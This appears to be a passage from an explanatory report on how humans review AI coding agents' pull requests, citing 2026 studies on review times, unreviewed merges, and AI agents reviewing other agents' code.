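Agents are also producing more work to review. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. If review is now the bottleneck, agents' pull requests should wait a long time for a decision.

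*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin, and found that projects merged (accepted) pull requests from all five faster than those from human developers. The paper suggests that people often give agents well-defined jobs, such as updating documentation. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the median review time was about 7 minutes for merged agent pull requests that did not affect security.

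People may have paid very little attention to many of these changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agents' pull requests in popular GitHub projects, collected in 2025, before Mythos Preview. In 84 per cent of cases, either nobody left a review or only other AI agents did. Some developers may have read the changes without leaving a comment, so the share that no person read is probably lower.

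The wait is much longer when people review more carefully. Agents' security changes took a median of 3.92 hours to review, about 36 times as long as other changes, and drew more than twice as many comments. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* attributes the added time partly to discussion and correction, so not all of it was idle waiting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review than code written by people.

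Developers also appear to choose which changes to review according to risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that sometimes merge changes without review, over a period beginning around May 2025. These projects skipped review for 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 per cent of their bug fixes. For human developers' changes, the figure was between 8 and 14 per cent whatever the type. The share of agents' changes merged without review fell steadily over the period.

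This evidence comes largely from public projects, and most of it compares products whose models change from month to month. Companies with private code may review it more strictly. The short average wait also isn't evidence that reviewers are keeping up, because waits would also be short in a project that had stopped reading most changes.

Faster agents will not reduce the workload of reviewers who read everything. If a job takes an agent 40 minutes and its review takes 20, two agents working continuously fill one reviewer's whole day. If the agents become twice as fast, one agent fills the day, and the second produces work the reviewer has no time to read. This is the fan-out problem again, except that the human is reading finished work instead of rescuing stuck machines.

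The obvious response is to hand the review to another AI. AI agents alone reviewed 59 per cent of the agents' pull requests that received a recorded review. Mythos Preview's testers saw it catch bugs that other capable models had missed. An AI reviewer can look for faults in the code and compare it with the written request, which may be enough when the request was complete. If the person left out something that mattered to them, the reviewer has only the same incomplete request to work from and may approve a program the person did not want.
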